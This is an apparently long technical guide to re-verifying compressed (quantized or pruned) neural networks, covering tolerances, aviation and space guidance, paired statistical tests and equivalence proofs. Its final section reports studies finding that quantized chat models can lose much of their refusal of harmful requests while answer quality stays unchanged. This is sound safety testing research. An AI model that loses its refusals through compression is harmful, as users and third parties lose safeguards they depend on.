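Suppose the camera model also estimates the distance to a person, and the estimate may be wrong by at most 0.50 metres on any test image. The original model's largest error is 0.38 metres, so the compressed model's estimates may differ from the original's by up to 0.12 metres. The requirements might also limit the bias, which is the average signed error, to 0.10 metres. If the original's bias is 0.04 metres, this limit allows a deviation of 0.06 metres. The compressed model must meet both limits, so the team has to use the smaller deviation, 0.06 metres.

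If the original model is exactly at its limit, only a compressed model with identical outputs would be good enough. If the original exceeds its limit, staying close to it doesn't show that the compressed model meets the limit.

Valot and colleagues' formula for mean squared error can underestimate how much compression increases it. They allow for a rise of ε² + 2ε × |bias|, where ε is the deviation and the bias is the original model's. That is enough if every output moves by the same amount in the same direction, but not in general. Suppose the original's estimates are 1 metre too high on half the images and 1 metre too low on the rest. Its bias is zero and its mean squared error is 1. If compression pushes every estimate 0.1 metres further from the truth, the mean squared error becomes 1.1² = 1.21, which exceeds the formula's limit of 1.01. Replacing the bias with the original's mean absolute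 error (here 1) gives the correct bound of 1.21.

For classification, Valot and colleagues calculate the lowest accuracy that score shifts of various sizes could cause, then find the largest shift that still meets the requirement. A team can also find this limit from decision margins. Suppose the camera must detect people in at least 98.5 per cent of 10,000 images, and the original model detects them in 9,900. The compressed model can miss up to 50 of those. The team sorts the 9,900 images by the original's margin and finds that the 51st smallest is 0.12. A score error below 0.06 cannot change the answer on that image or on any with a larger margin, so 0.06 is the limit.

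However, all 50 lost images could show children in dark coats. The tolerance protects only the measures the team derived it from, so the team should repeat the calculation and set a separate limit for each group of people that matters.

This method saves little work on the labelled test images, because a team that runs the compressed model on all of them can just as easily calculate its accuracy. But measuring a deviation needs no labels, so the team can also run both models on a million unlabelled images from test drives and inspect those where any score differs by 0.06 or more. Valot and colleagues define preservation over a set of test inputs, so even a perfect result doesn't show what happens on other inputs. Showing that requires a proof. They report that in their industrial examples, models with reduced precision or running on an embedded computer could keep the original's verified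 properties.

### Setting acceptance criteria

The team should write down its limits before it sees any results for the compressed model, so that it isn't tempted to accept whatever loss occurred. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), which European space agencies and companies wrote for their own projects, says developers should define acceptable performance from the mission's requirements and not from the model's scores alone. Its rule of thumb is that an F1 score above 0.9 is very good and that developers should discard a model below 0.8, though it stresses that the right level depends on the application. By that rule, a team would have rejected the intrusion detector in Biswas's study, which had a macro-F1 of 0.542, before compressing it.

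An F1 score is a poor criterion for the reversing camera because it gives missed people and false alarms similar weight. It is better to set a separate limit for each kind of error. The team might require the compressed model to detect at least 99 per cent of children in dark coats, brake for a shadow in no more than one in 1,000 manoeuvres, and never miss the same person for longer than half a second.

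Each limit also needs enough test data to check it. If the model missed 1 per cent of children, it would still have a 0.99ⁿ chance of detecting the child in every one of n independent images. This chance first falls below 5 per cent at 299 images. A team with only 50 images could therefore get a perfect result and still not know whether the model meets the limit.

### What EASA and ECSS ask developers to repeat

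EASA's concept paper divides changes to a trained model between two stages of development, and the stage affects how much work the developer has to repeat. An optimisation that affects the model's behaviour or performance belongs to the learning stage, and EASA gives pruning and quantization as examples. The developer documents the change, assesses its effect and puts the optimised model through the same verification as any other trained model. This means measuring its performance on the test data, testing each requirement, and checking its stability under small disturbances, its robustness in adverse conditions and the predicted bounds on how well it will do on new data.

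In the later implementation stage, EASA allows only optimisations that leave behaviour and performance unchanged. Its examples are the choice of arithmetic, such as fixed-point numbers, and Winograd algorithms, which compute a convolution with fewer multiplications. Fixed-point arithmetic is an odd example, since converting a model to 8-bit fixed point is a form of quantization. It may be included because EASA asks the developer to confirm that no effect on behaviour is expected, "taking into account the expected tolerances". If so, a quantized model that stays within the tolerance could count as an implementation detail, and a developer with a loose tolerance could avoid much of the repeated verification. Deriving the tolerance from the safety requirements, as Valot and colleagues propose, makes such avoidance harder.

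After implementation, the developer lists the properties that the model must keep and verifies that no transformation has damaged them. EASA expects this to require special techniques such as formal methods, which use mathematical proof. It also notes that current formal methods appear limited to local evaluations, which cover only a small part of the possible inputs. For now, developers will probably have to rely mainly on tests for the rest.

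EASA also asks developers to analyse the differences between the computer used for training and the one used for verification. They can skip this analysis if they verify all the model's properties on the target device. If new requirements arise during implementation, developers have to send them back to the people responsible for the safety assessment. For example, the camera's quantized model might need a lower confidence threshold for braking, and the safety engineers would have to check how many false alarms that causes.

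Repeating a test on the same images can make its result less trustworthy. EASA warns that returning to training after seeing the test results may invalidate the test set, and the developer may then need a new, independent one. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) accepts evaluating several models on one test set, but only under careful control. Compression makes this problem more likely because new builds take little effort to make. If a team makes twenty builds and ships the one with the best test score, that score probably overstates how well the build will perform in use. The team should choose between builds on one set of images and test the chosen build on another.

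The ECSS handbook's guidance is simpler. Developers may repeat all the evaluation and test steps on an optimised model, whichever optimisation they used, but they don't have to. The optimisations include pruning, quantization, distillation and changes made by compilers. The tests include noisy inputs, inputs unlike the training data, inputs that an attacker has altered to cause mistakes, and flipped bits in the weights, which simulate the effect of radiation in space. The handbook does not cover the most critical class of space software.

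If the optimised model does badly, ECSS recommends trying another method, such as pruning instead of quantization when the hardware can handle ordinary floating-point numbers. The developer can also simulate quantization's rounding during training. If no method gives acceptable results, the developer can go back to a smaller design, or retrain with more data of the kind the model failed on. Each remedy produces a new model, so the developer has to restart the tests. ECSS also advises testing on the development computer first and then on the target hardware, where the developer can measure running time and power consumption.

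### Aviation rules in late 2026

None of this aviation guidance is yet a final standard. Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper covers machine learning that assists people or works with them. EASA (2026) has since released Proposed Issue 03, which extends the guidance to more AI techniques and to systems that operate without a person present. EASA accepted comments on it until 12 August, and still called it a proposed issue in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026).

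EASA's formal rules are also unfinished. Comments on its first proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Until the rules are final, EASA can apply parts of the concept paper to individual certification projects.

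The European industry body EUROCAE and its partner SAE International are writing a more detailed standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the first international standard on developing and certifying AI built into aircraft and ground equipment. The two organisations have repeatedly postponed its publication. In mid-2025, EUROCAE aimed to publish it by the end of that year. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025, and a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a new target of June 2026. The working group's current page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases should follow by mid-2027.

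According to Valot and colleagues, the draft covers supervised models that finish learning before use. It applies only to functions whose failure would have minor or major consequences, which excludes the two most severe classes, hazardous and catastrophic. It requires an unambiguous description of the trained model to link design and implementation. If the version on the aircraft preserves what this description specifies, the developer does not have to repeat the design-stage verification.

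The order of work therefore matters for a compressed model. If the team compresses the model before final verification and then writes the description, the test results apply to the compressed version. If it compresses the model afterwards, the description and results apply to the original, and the team has to show that they still hold for the compressed model.

### What to test again on the reversing camera

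Suppose the camera team has finished testing its original model and then quantizes the weights and activations to 8 bits without retraining. The table applies the reasoning above to the evidence the team already has. A carmaker would also consult ISO/PAS 8800, the international specification on AI safety in road vehicles.

| Property or evidence | Does it still hold? | What the team does now |
|---|---|---|
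| Hazard analysis and operating domain | Yes, if the system's task and conditions are unchanged | Review any new requirement that quantization creates, such as a different braking threshold |
| Labelled test images | Yes, unless the team used them to choose between builds | Collect new images if it did |
| Overall accuracy | No, but it serves as a baseline | Run the full test set again and compare the result with the requirement |
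| Detection of children, crouching people and other small groups | No, even if overall accuracy is unchanged | Test each group against its own limit, and inspect images where the two models disagree |
| Distance estimates | Yes, on the tested images, if the deviation stays within the tolerance derived from the limits | Measure the largest deviation, or calculate the errors again |
| Longest run of missed images | No, because new errors may come in a row | Replay video of people behind the car and time each gap in detection |
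| Performance with noise, fog, rain and low sun | No | Repeat each condition separately, including combinations such as low sun on a steep ramp |
| Confidence threshold for braking | No, because scores can shift when answers do not | Measure calibration again and reset the threshold on images kept separate from the final test |
| Response to unfamiliar inputs | No | Repeat the tests with images from outside the operating domain |
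| Mathematical proofs about the original | No, unless they allow for the rounding error | Prove the property for the quantized model, or prove a limit on its deviation |
| Speed and memory use measured on a server | No, and these figures never applied to the car | Measure both on the car's chip |
| Known weaknesses of the original | Assume that they remain | Test them again, and correct the original if the quantized model still fails |

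## Comparing the compressed model with the original, by tests and by proof

Most of the repeat tests on the camera use images that the original model has already processed, so the team can compare the two models' answers image by image. This is far more informative than comparing their accuracy figures.

### The paired test

The test takes four steps.

1. The team chooses the images and the groups it will examine.
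2. It runs both models on the same images, prepared in the same way.
3. It counts the losses (images that only the original gets right) and the gains (images that only the compressed model gets right).
4. It subtracts the losses from the gains to get the net change, and adds the two to get the number of changed results.

In the earlier example with 10,000 images of people, the counts are these:

| | Compressed model right | Compressed model wrong |
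|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 9,860 | 40 losses |
| **Original wrong** | 40 gains | 60 |

The net change is zero, but 80 answers differ. If a model chooses among many classes, the two versions can also give different wrong answers for the same image, so the team should count those images separately.

A compressed model can match the original's accuracy and still give different answers. In *Towards Understanding Model Quantization for Reliable Deep Neural Network Deployment*, Hu, Guo and colleagues quantized ResNet50, a network that identified animals in photographs from wildlife cameras. One 8-bit version had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but 326 of its 8,154 answers were different. Since accuracy did not change, as many answers must have gone from right to wrong as from wrong to right, with at most 163 of each.

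McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the net change. It ignores every image on which both models are right or both are wrong. If compression were as likely to fix an answer as to break one, the changed results would split between losses and gains like tosses of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the one observed. When there are more than about 25 changed results, a simple formula is accurate enough:

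McNemar's statistic = (losses − gains)² ÷ (losses + gains)

A value above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 5 per cent when testing for a change in either direction. For the camera, the statistic is (40 − 40)² ÷ 80 = 0. McNemar's test gives no sign of a problem because it measures only the net change, so the team also has to look at the 80 images.

The test is most useful for small losses of accuracy. Suppose the original gets 950 of 1,000 images right and the compressed model gets 942, having lost nine correct answers and gained one. If losses and gains were equally likely, the probability of at least nine losses in ten changes would be 11 ÷ 1,024, or about 1 per cent, so the drop in accuracy is probably real. A team that treated the scores as coming from separate samples would calculate a standard error of about 1 percentage point for the difference and dismiss the 0.8-point drop as noise.

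*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) applies this one-sided version of the test to language models optimized to run faster, and shows that it can detect drops in accuracy that look too small to matter. But a high p-value is not evidence of safety. Four losses and no gains give a p-value of 1 in 16, which most people would not call significant even though every change was for the worse.

### A mild build as a control

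The compressed model and the original can disagree for reasons other than compression. The conversion tool may resize images differently, or the new software may add numbers in another order. Retraining after pruning also changes some answers.

A very mildly compressed build, such as a 16-bit one, helps to separate these causes. Its weights have hardly changed, so if it often disagrees with the original, the cause is probably the tools or the test. The team should make this build with the same tool as the build it wants to ship, and run both on the same device.

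Hu and colleagues found that the choice of conversion tool matters. They converted ResNet20, a small image network, with two common tools and tested it on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10.

| Tool | Disagreements at 16 bits | Disagreements at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| CoreML (Apple) | 7 | 181 |
| TensorFlow Lite (Google) | 54 | 456 |

With TensorFlow Lite, roughly 400 more answers changed at 8 bits than at 16, although accuracy at 8 bits differed from the original's by only 0.04 points. Comparison with the 16-bit build can also help locate a serious fault. In the wildlife test, the 8-bit TensorFlow Lite build of another network, DenseNet-121, lost 19 points of accuracy and changed 2,830 of 8,154 answers. The 16-bit build lost only 0.12 points and changed 167 answers, so the problem probably lay in the 8-bit conversion rather than the test images.

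If the team retrains the compressed model, it needs a separate control, the original model given the same amount of extra training without compression. For a chat model that picks its words partly at random, the team can run the original twice and count how often the answers differ. *When LLMs get significantly worse* cites work in which supposedly lossless optimizations shifted the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 9 per cent. Without a control, a team could mistake a shift of that size for damage from quantization.

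Tests on clean images can also understate how often a compressed model will disagree with its original in use. On 10,000 images of handwritten digits, one of Hu and colleagues' 8-bit builds disagreed with its original 14 times. When they added artificial fog to the images, it disagreed 542 times, while accuracy changed by only 0.78 points. In 82 per cent of all their comparisons, altered or unfamiliar data produced more disagreements than ordinary test data. This is another reason to test each condition separately.

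### Testing each group separately

McNemar's test is more useful when the team applies it to each group separately. Among children in dark coats, the compressed camera model has forty losses and no gains. If losses and gains were equally likely, the chance of all forty being losses would be about one in a trillion.

The team has to name the groups in advance. If it looks at the forty losses first, notices the dark coats and then tests that group on the same images, the p-value means little, because some pattern will turn up in almost any set of losses. It can still test the pattern on new images.

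Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 independent groups and a 5 per cent threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to 64 per cent. Dividing the threshold by the number of groups fixes this but makes small losses harder to detect. A group tested alone needs at least five losses without a gain to fall below 5 per cent. One of 20 groups needs at least nine to fall below 0.25 per cent, so a group with fewer than nine images can never reach that level.

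Kamal and Talbert (2025), in *Downsized and Compromised?*, compared compressed and original models on data about people. They trained small networks to predict whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a patient had a severe injury and whether an employer would hire a job applicant. They then made an 8-bit version and a pruned version of each network, with further training in both cases, and repeated everything ten times. They measured agreement as the share of people who got the same answer from both models. They also used a chi-squared test to check whether the two models gave each answer at the same rate.

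| Task and build | Original's accuracy | Compressed model's accuracy | Agreement | Runs with a significant shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, 8-bit | 0.826 | 0.820 | 0.896 | 1 of 10 |
| Reoffending, 80% pruned | 0.826 | 0.708 | 0.740 | 9 of 10 |
| Hiring, 8-bit | 0.778 | 0.778 | 0.970 | 8 of 10 |
| Hiring, 95% pruned | 0.778 | 0.778 | 0.954 | 6 of 10 |

The hiring results are the most interesting because accuracy did not change. The test set had about 13,600 applicants, so 97 per cent agreement means the 8-bit model changed the answer for roughly 400 of them. The chi-squared test flagged a run only if the number of people the model would hire rose or fell by at least about 160, so most of the changed answers in the flagged runs went in the same direction. That direction probably varied between runs, since the average results hardly moved. The extra training could have caused some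 of this variation. Kamal and Talbert have no uncompressed control with the same training, so they can't rule this out.

Kamal and Talbert also tested groups by age, sex and race. For the 8-bit reoffending model, the test found a significant shift in three of ten runs when they divided defendants by age, and in one of ten for sex or race. A standard fairness score, which adds up the differences in error rates between groups, improved slightly for age, from 0.081 to 0.075, so a team that checked only this score would have missed the shift.

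Their chi-squared test is weaker than it could be because it compares totals without matching each person's two answers. In one run, the original predicted that 238 of 605 women would reoffend, and the 8-bit model predicted 213. The chi-squared statistic for these totals is about 2.2, which is not significant. McNemar's test instead compares the number of changes in each direction. If the 8-bit model changed the answer for 63 of the women, about the rate for the whole dataset, with 44 changes in one direction and 19 in the other, McNemar's statistic would be 25² ÷ 63 = 9.9, which is clearly significant. Neither test detects changes when equal numbers of people switch in each direction.

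### How rare a failure a test can rule out

The earlier example needed 299 images without a miss to rule out a 1 per cent failure rate. The same calculation works for any rate. If a model passes n independent trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate p is the value at which its chance of passing them all falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

Ten thousand trials without a failure therefore rule out failure rates above about 0.03 per cent. To show that the camera misses fewer than one person in a million manoeuvres, the team would need 3 million manoeuvres without a miss. With one failure in n trials, the bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, and with two, to about 6.3 ÷ n. The Clopper–Pearson method gives exact bounds for any number of failures.

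The trials have to be independent and typical of real use. A camera that takes thirty images a second produces a million in just over nine hours, but thirty nearly identical images of one child amount to little more than one trial. The team should therefore count separate encounters with people, not images. If none of those encounters took place in fog, the bound does not apply to fog.

The same formula works for disagreements, which the team can count without labels. The compressed model can be wrong on an image only if the original is also wrong or the two disagree, so

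compressed model's failure rate ≤ original's failure rate + disagreement rate

Suppose the team has shown with 95 per cent confidence that the original fails on at most 0.1 per cent of images. It then finds no disagreement between the two models on 30,000 independent unlabelled images, which shows with 95 per cent confidence that they disagree on at most 0.01 per cent. Together, these bounds imply that the compressed model fails on at most 0.11 per cent of images. Confidence in that figure is at least 90 per cent, because each bound has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong.

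This way of reusing old evidence works only if disagreements are very rare. Hu and colleagues' 8-bit ResNet50 disagreed with its original on 4 per cent of images, so the method could not show that the compressed model's failure rate was below 4 per cent, even if the original made no errors.

### Searching for disagreements automatically

Random testing finds rare disagreements slowly. A team can start with inputs that have small decision margins, since disagreements tend to occur there. Hu and colleagues confirmed this on real images. In their ResNet20 example, the original model was at least 80 per cent confident on 462 of 500 images whose answer did not change after compression, but on only 110 of 536 whose answer did.

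*Detecting and Repairing Deviated Outputs of Compressed Models* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) presents CompD, a tool that alters images to make the two models disagree. CompD starts with an ordinary image and measures how confident each model is in the original model's answer. It then calculates which small changes to the pixels would raise the original's confidence in that answer and lower the compressed model's, applies them, and repeats this up to ten times. The search succeeds if the original keeps its answer and the compressed model gives a different one.

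For pruned models, CompD also looks for neurons that are active in the original but not in the compressed model, and tries to widen that difference. This raised the number of successes by only 0.2 to 9 per cent.

Li, Pang and colleagues tested three image networks trained on CIFAR-10. They either pruned 75 per cent of the weights in the convolution layers or quantized the networks to 8 bits, and retrained them in both cases. They searched up to 50,000 altered images for each version.

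| Build | Original's accuracy (%) | Compressed model's accuracy (%) | Disagreements found |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, pruned | 93.12 | 92.78 | 1,731 |
| ResNet18, pruned | 95.80 | 95.80 | 1,959 |
| DenseNet121, pruned | 96.16 | 95.82 | 1,417 |
| VGG11, 8-bit | 92.90 | 92.78 | 767 |
| ResNet18, 8-bit | 95.66 | 95.76 | 554 |
| DenseNet121, 8-bit | 96.16 | 95.16 | 2,751 |

The pruned ResNet18 had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but the search found 1,959 images on which the two gave different answers. CompD generated these images to cause disagreement, so such counts are not failure rates. Up to ten of the images can come from the same starting image, so they do not represent 1,959 separate weaknesses. For the quantized networks, the search used a 32-bit simulation, which can behave slightly differently from the real 8-bit model.

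Li, Pang and colleagues then retrained the compressed models on the images they had found, with the original's answers as labels. Only 617 of the 1,959 images still fooled the pruned ResNet18, and none of the 554 still fooled the 8-bit version. Accuracy fell by about 0.1 points in each case. But when they ran CompD again on the retrained models, they found nearly as many new disagreements as before.

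When Hu and colleagues retrained original models on the disagreements and quantized them again, new disagreements likewise replaced the old ones. Retraining can therefore fix known cases, but a team should not treat this as evidence that the model is safe. A better use of the search is to show people the images it finds so they can look for a pattern, such as dark coats.

### What a proof of equivalence establishes

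Even large tests can miss dangerous cases. For example, simulations of aircraft collision avoidance have missed collisions. A proof covers every input in a stated region, including untested ones.

Two properties are common. With f for the original, g for the compressed model and X for the region, they are:

- top-1 equivalence: for every input x in X, the highest-scoring answer of f(x) is also the highest-scoring answer of g(x)
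- equivalence within a tolerance e: for every input x in X, no score in g(x) differs from the same score in f(x) by more than e

*When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) describes equivalence checking as a question about two fixed networks. A proof for one 4-bit build therefore does not cover another with a different scale factor or clipping rule. The proof also applies only to a chosen region of inputs. For example, if the region contains every image that differs from one photograph by at most 1 per cent in each pixel, the proof does not cover images outside that region.

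A small network shows how such a proof works. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂. Each neuron is a ReLU, which passes on a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The compressed version rounds each weight to the nearest tenth.

| | Original | Compressed |
|---|---|---|
| Sum for h₁ | 0.83x₁ − 0.42x₂ | 0.8x₁ − 0.4x₂ |
| Sum for h₂ | −0.36x₁ + 0.74x₂ | −0.4x₁ + 0.7x₂ |
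| Output score | 0.92h₁ − 0.57h₂ | 0.9h₁ − 0.6h₂ |

The rounding errors in the first row are 0.03 and 0.02, and no input exceeds 1, so the sum for h₁ changes by at most 0.05. The sum for h₂ changes by at most 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. A ReLU never makes the difference between two numbers larger, so these limits also hold for h₁ and h₂ themselves.

In the output, each hidden neuron adds two kinds of error. One is the error it already carries, multiplied by its new weight. The other is the rounding error of that weight, multiplied by the neuron's largest possible value, which is 0.83 for h₁ and 0.74 for h₂. The total is at most

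0.9 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.83 + 0.6 × 0.08 + 0.03 × 0.74 = 0.132

If a positive score means "person", the two networks must agree on every input for which the original's score is more than 0.132 above or below zero. But the largest possible difference between their scores is 0.044, when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. The bound of 0.132 is three times that because it adds up worst cases that cannot happen together. For example, h₁ is largest when x₂ is 0, but h₂ is then zero.

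This excess tends to grow with every layer, so better methods track how the errors depend on each other. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) notes that ordinary verification tools have difficulty giving tight limits on the difference between two networks. Tools that carry the difference itself from layer to layer, as the calculation above does, do better when the networks have the same structure and similar weights. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* instead follows each network separately, using shapes called zonotopes that record which errors come from the same source.

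### Semidefinite bounds

Li, Drummond and Duncan (2020), in *Robust error bounds for quantised and pruned neural networks*, found a way to consider all the neurons of both networks at once. They describe each ReLU by facts that hold for any input:

- output ≥ 0
- output ≥ input
- (output − input) × output = 0

They add similar facts about the range of the inputs, the rounding and the way pairs of neurons relate to each other. They then look for the smallest constants a, b, c and d for which

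(difference in output)² ≤ a + b × |x|² + c × |x′|² + d × |x − x′|²

where x is the original's input and x′ is the compressed model's, which may be a rounded copy of x. The method gives each fact a weight and adds them together. If the weighted facts leave no room for a difference above the limit, the limit holds for every input in the range. Finding the best weights is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimization problem that standard software can solve reliably.

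The limits are safe but often too cautious, because they allow for every combination of values that satisfies the facts, including some the networks never produce. Li, Drummond and Duncan tested the method on random networks with one input, one output and at most four hidden layers of ten neurons. They rounded the weights to multiples of 0.25 in one experiment and removed eight of 20 hidden neurons in another. The limits held every time but became looser as the networks grew.

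Computing time is a bigger obstacle. It grows with the sixth power of the number of neurons, and memory grows with the fourth power, so doubling the number of neurons multiplies the time by 64 and the memory by 16. If a network with 40 neurons took one second, a network with 300 would take about two days.

### Using counterexamples to choose the number of bits

Matos, Bessa and colleagues (2022), in *CEG4N*, made verification part of the compression process. Their tool works in a loop.

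1. A search program proposes a number of bits for each layer, using as few as possible while keeping the original's answers on a small set of examples.
2. A verifier looks for an input in the chosen regions on which the quantized network gives a different answer.
3. If it finds one, the tool adds this counterexample to the set and returns to the first step.
4. If the verifier proves that no such input exists, the tool accepts the quantized network.

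Matos and colleagues tried the tool on five networks from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each takes five inputs, such as the speed and position of a nearby aircraft, and has 300 ReLU neurons. The tool verified all five within minutes, with between 5 and 14 bits per layer. It also handled two tiny networks that recognize handwritten digits, but only when at most ten of the 784 pixels could vary; it ran out of time when all of them could.

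Every successful run finished at the first attempt, so the experiments never tested whether counterexamples help the tool find a better network. The proofs also covered only small regions around one example per class. On a dataset of iris flowers, the tool proved equivalence in those regions, but accuracy still fell from 93.33 to 83.33 per cent. The proof was still correct because the new errors lay outside the regions.

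The verifier's proofs also applied only if the quantized network calculated in high precision, with only the weights rounded. Running the network on a chip that uses 8-bit arithmetic throughout would require another proof.

### Why a proof at one precision does not carry over to another

*Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (2022) treats the exact, 32-bit and quantized versions of a network as different functions that share the same weights. A property that holds for one version may not hold for another. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner showed in 2020 that a network's robustness, meaning that its answer stays the same under small changes to the input, does not necessarily improve or decline steadily as the number of bits increases.

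The earlier camera example with the weights 0.80, −0.29, −0.29 and −0.18 shows how this can happen. The proof must show that the sum stays positive, and the answer remains "person", when each of the four inputs moves away from 1 by up to 0.025. The worst change lowers the sum by 0.025 times the total of the absolute weights, so the largest change the model can tolerate is the sum before the change divided by that total.

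| Version | Sum | Largest change it tolerates | Does the property hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.040 | 0.0256 | Yes |
| 8-bit | 0.038 | 0.0242 | No |
| 7-bit | 0.038 | 0.0244 | No |
| 6-bit | 0.052 | 0.0333 | Yes |
| 5-bit | 0.107 | 0.0714 | Yes |
| 4-bit | −0.114 | Already wrong | No |
| 3-bit | 0.000 | 0 | No |
| 2-bit | 0.800 | 1.0000 | Yes |

A proof for the original would not hold for the 8-bit version, and a proof for the 5-bit version would not hold for the 4-bit one. A team that proved the property at 6 bits could not assume that it holds at 8. The 2-bit version is the most robust, but only because rounding has removed all its negative weights, so it answers "person" to almost any input.

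Attacks on real image networks also give uneven results. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 images that a common attack had altered to cause mistakes. Accuracy was 61 per cent with 1-bit weights, 39 with 2 bits, 44 with 3 bits and 38 with 4 bits, compared with 47 per cent for the 32-bit network. These tests used particular attacks, so they do not prove how robust any version is.

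Some of the work done to prove the original network's properties can help verify the compressed one. A verifier usually divides the problem into cases according to which ReLUs are active, and rules out each case by finding a contradiction. *MUC-G4* (2025) checks whether the same contradictions still hold in the compressed network. Many still held after quantization. Pruning changed the relationships between neurons more, so the new proof took more computation. In both cases, the verifier has to check the compressed network itself.

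### How large a network can be

Faster computers alone are unlikely to remove the size limit. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) shows that checking a quantized network exactly is PSPACE-hard, so the computing time of every known method grows exponentially in the worst case. The report's improvements verify networks several orders of magnitude faster than earlier tools, but they cannot change this worst case.

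More recent work describes the same problem. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* says that verification is limited for quantized networks, while methods for ordinary networks are mature. *MUC-G4* reports that its own method may be too slow overall. *ARQ* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) notes that many methods that give guaranteed answers have been practical only for small networks and datasets.

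Statistical methods can handle much larger networks. Yang and colleagues use randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. The more often the copies agree, the further the image can change before that answer could be different:

guaranteed distance = noise level × Φ⁻¹(lower bound on the share of copies that agree)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With a noise level of 0.25 and a lower bound of 99 per cent, the distance is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. Yang and colleagues use this measure to choose the number of bits for each layer, and they tested the method on ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs.

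The guarantee has a small chance of being wrong because it comes from a sample of noisy copies. The distance is a total over the whole image, so if an attacker spread a distance of 0.58 evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, each value would change by less than half of one of the usual 256 brightness levels. The guarantee applies only to the majority vote, so the device has to run the model many times per image, which uses up some of the computing power that compression saved. It also concerns only small changes to an image and does not show that the compressed model agrees with the original.

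*SimCert* (2026) provides probabilistic certificates that a quantized or pruned network behaves similarly to its original. Such a certificate is more realistic than an exact proof for a reversing camera, which has many pixels and a large network. Exact proofs are practical for networks like those in ACAS Xu, which have a few inputs and a few hundred neurons. Engineers can also use the results of those proofs to decide when a safety monitor should intervene.

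## Testing the safety behaviour of quantized chat models

Chat models are far too large to verify with exact proofs, so a team has to judge a quantized one by its answers. Quality tests check whether those answers are correct, coherent and similar to a reference answer. Safety tests measure, among other things, how often the model refuses harmful requests. A team that is short of time may run only the quality tests and assume that if the model still answers well, it still refuses harmful requests.

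### Can answer quality replace safety tests?

*The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that compression can change a model's safety even when its ordinary answers stay intact. Rounding doesn't target any particular behaviour, so refusals might be expected to survive if thousands of ordinary answers do. But compression tools preserve whatever their optimization objective measures, such as accuracy on common tasks, and safety can depend on information that the objective ignores. The paper adds that the change can go either way, so a compressed model may also be safer than its original.

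In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested the assumption directly on 51 combinations of model and number format, covering six models with about 1 to 7 billion weights each and three families of formats.

GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers. Its quantization presets have names such as Q4_K_M, where the digit gives the approximate number of bits per weight, and most presets store some parts of the model more precisely than others. AWQ and GPTQ are methods that use sample texts, called calibration data, to produce 4-bit weights. AWQ uses the texts to find weights that multiply large activations, and rescales them so that rounding causes less error. GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts those not yet rounded to compensate for each error.

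Each combination answered 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts. Kadadekar counted a build as a hidden failure if its quality score fell by no more than 2 points, or rose, while its refusal rate on harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. Nine builds met this definition. The quality score in the table is BERTScore, which measures how close an answer's meaning is to a reference answer's.

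| Model | Format | Change in quality score | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

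A tenth build narrowly missed the definition of a hidden failure because its quality fell by 2.1 points. Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds were hidden failures. Two others, both of Qwen2.5 1.5B, lost quality as well as refusals, so a quality test would have caught them.

The size of the losses depends on how refusals are counted. The table's figures seem to come from a keyword check, which looks for typical refusal phrases such as an apology. When a language model judged the replies instead, the largest changes were 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ. For one build of Mistral 7B, the keyword check and the judge model gave refusal rates 65 points apart. A second, stronger judge model relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first on 90 per cent of them. The relabelling did not change the category of any of the ten builds, but no human checked the labels.

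The software may also explain part of the difference between formats. Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds with llama.cpp and the AWQ and GPTQ builds with other programs, which may prepare a chat request differently. The study has no 8-bit AWQ or GPTQ build as a mildly compressed control. It is also the work of one independent researcher and covers only small models and single requests in English.

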